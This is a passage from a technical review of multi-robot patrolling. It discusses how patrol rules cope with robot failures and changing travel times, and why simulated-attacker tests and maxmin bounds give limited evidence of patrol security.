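Local rules are attractive partly because they keep working when the team or the map changes. Ward, Richards and Hunt (2025) point out in *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol* that a robot failure or a blocked route can invalidate tours planned in advance. Such changes can also invalidate most of the game-theoretic strategies in earlier sections. For example, a joint strategy for five robots doesn't specify what four should do, and on a closed fence the remaining robots have to spread out again.

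Kobayashi and colleagues tested their rule by removing 20 per cent of the team after 12 hours and returning it 12 hours later. Average idleness, adjusted for the number of working robots, stayed stable. Unadjusted idleness still rises when robots are removed. A drop from nine patrolling robots to seven would raise it by about 29 per cent if the work divides evenly. Before the failure, the robots had settled into roles, some near the base station and others far from it. The remaining robots rearranged these roles without instructions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran only one trial for each condition.

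The rule also needs little communication. When each message could carry only 8 of the map's 400 entries, idleness rose by less than 10 per cent even in the largest team, where the robots depend most on messages to avoid duplicate visits.

Patil and colleagues' method adapts differently because each patroller's probabilities depend only on those of the patrollers planned before it. Losing the last patroller doesn't affect the others' plans, but losing the first leaves all the later plans based on a missing patroller. *Attrition-Aware Adaptation for Multi-Agent Patrolling* (2023) presents a method that limits how many of the remaining patrollers must change routes after a loss, and proves a bound on how much performance falls.

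Ward and colleagues studied changing travel times and did not remove any robots. In one set of tests, routes slowed to a tenth of their normal speed for long periods. Robots that ignored the changes had 2.5 to 4.3 times their usual average idleness. A simple remedy is for each robot to record how long a route took and tell the others. Ward and colleagues also let old information fade. If a robot last updated its estimate W of a route's travel time t seconds ago, it replaces the estimate with

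$$(1-\phi)^t\,W+\bigl(1-(1-\phi)^t\bigr)\,\overline W$$

where $\overline W$ is the average over all routes. (The paper prints the second weight as $\phi^t$, which would make old estimates shrink towards zero instead of the average.) With their value of φ = 0.0025, an observation loses half its influence in about 277 seconds.

Across three patterns of change, recording travel times lowered average idleness by 6.6 per cent, fading by 8.0 per cent, and perfect knowledge of the routes by 15.4 per cent. In a simulation using 24 hours of traffic predictions for Bristol, even perfect knowledge lowered idleness by only 1.8 per cent, because traffic slowed most roads at the same time and the best route usually didn't change.

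One of the patrol rules in these tests was a small neural network from *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling* (Ward, McConville and Hunt, 2024), which reports that its networks beat existing rules both on idleness and against a simulated intruder. This network hardly used travel times, and wrong ones barely affected its idleness.

None of these tests of failures and changing routes included an attacker. An intruder who sees a robot break down can attack before the other robots cover for it, and such a brief lapse would barely change the average idleness over 12 hours.

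### What a failed attack proves

When a simulated attacker fails, the test shows only that this attacker failed. With 12 robots, the 2023 learner succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the new one 44 per cent, on the same recordings. A security manager who tested with only the older learner would have thought the building much safer than it was. The new learner isn't the best possible attacker either. The researchers designed it for short observation periods, and it hardly improves after the first hour. Measuring exploitability on a large road network involves the same difficulty, because a trained intruder may miss the best route.

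The perfect-foresight attacker gives an upper limit on the success rate, because no attacker could do better on those recordings. For 12 robots, the best real attacker therefore succeeds between 44 and 89 per cent of the time, apart from sampling error. That range is too wide for a manager to judge whether the patrol is adequate.

Patil and colleagues tested their patrols against three types of intruder, each of which has to move through the map to reach a target. The most capable type knows the patrollers' probabilities and updates its estimate of where they are after each step without being caught. The patrols beat random walks in every test. Finding the intruder's best path is computationally intractable in general, which Patil and colleagues count as an advantage. But an intruder needs only a good path, and even the best one may be easy to find on a particular map.

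A patrol can also do well in a test because the attacker misunderstands it. John and colleagues show that an attacker who sees a robot's positions but not its memory can underestimate how well the robot patrols. Such an attacker may choose a bad moment to strike. Once the attacker works out the hidden rule, the same patrol may be easy to beat.

A maxmin value avoids these problems because it covers every attacker in the model. In *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, Agmon, Sadov and colleagues describe this value as a lower bound on the performance of a team of robots on a closed fence.

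However, the bound is guaranteed only under the model's assumptions. Agmon and colleagues analyse the fence but leave to future work the cases where robots differ in ability or places differ in value. Many of the programs in earlier sections also assume that every move takes exactly one step and that no robot breaks down. The simulator used for the 2025 attack tests includes the robots' laser sensors and errors in their position estimates, which the game-theoretic models leave out.

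Maxmin values can also be too pessimistic to be useful. When attacks are too quick for the robots to keep every place within reach, every patrol has a guaranteed value of zero against an intruder who can see the robots, so the maxmin value gives no reason to prefer one patrol to another. A simulated attacker with limited time and imperfect predictions still succeeds more often against some of these patrols than others.
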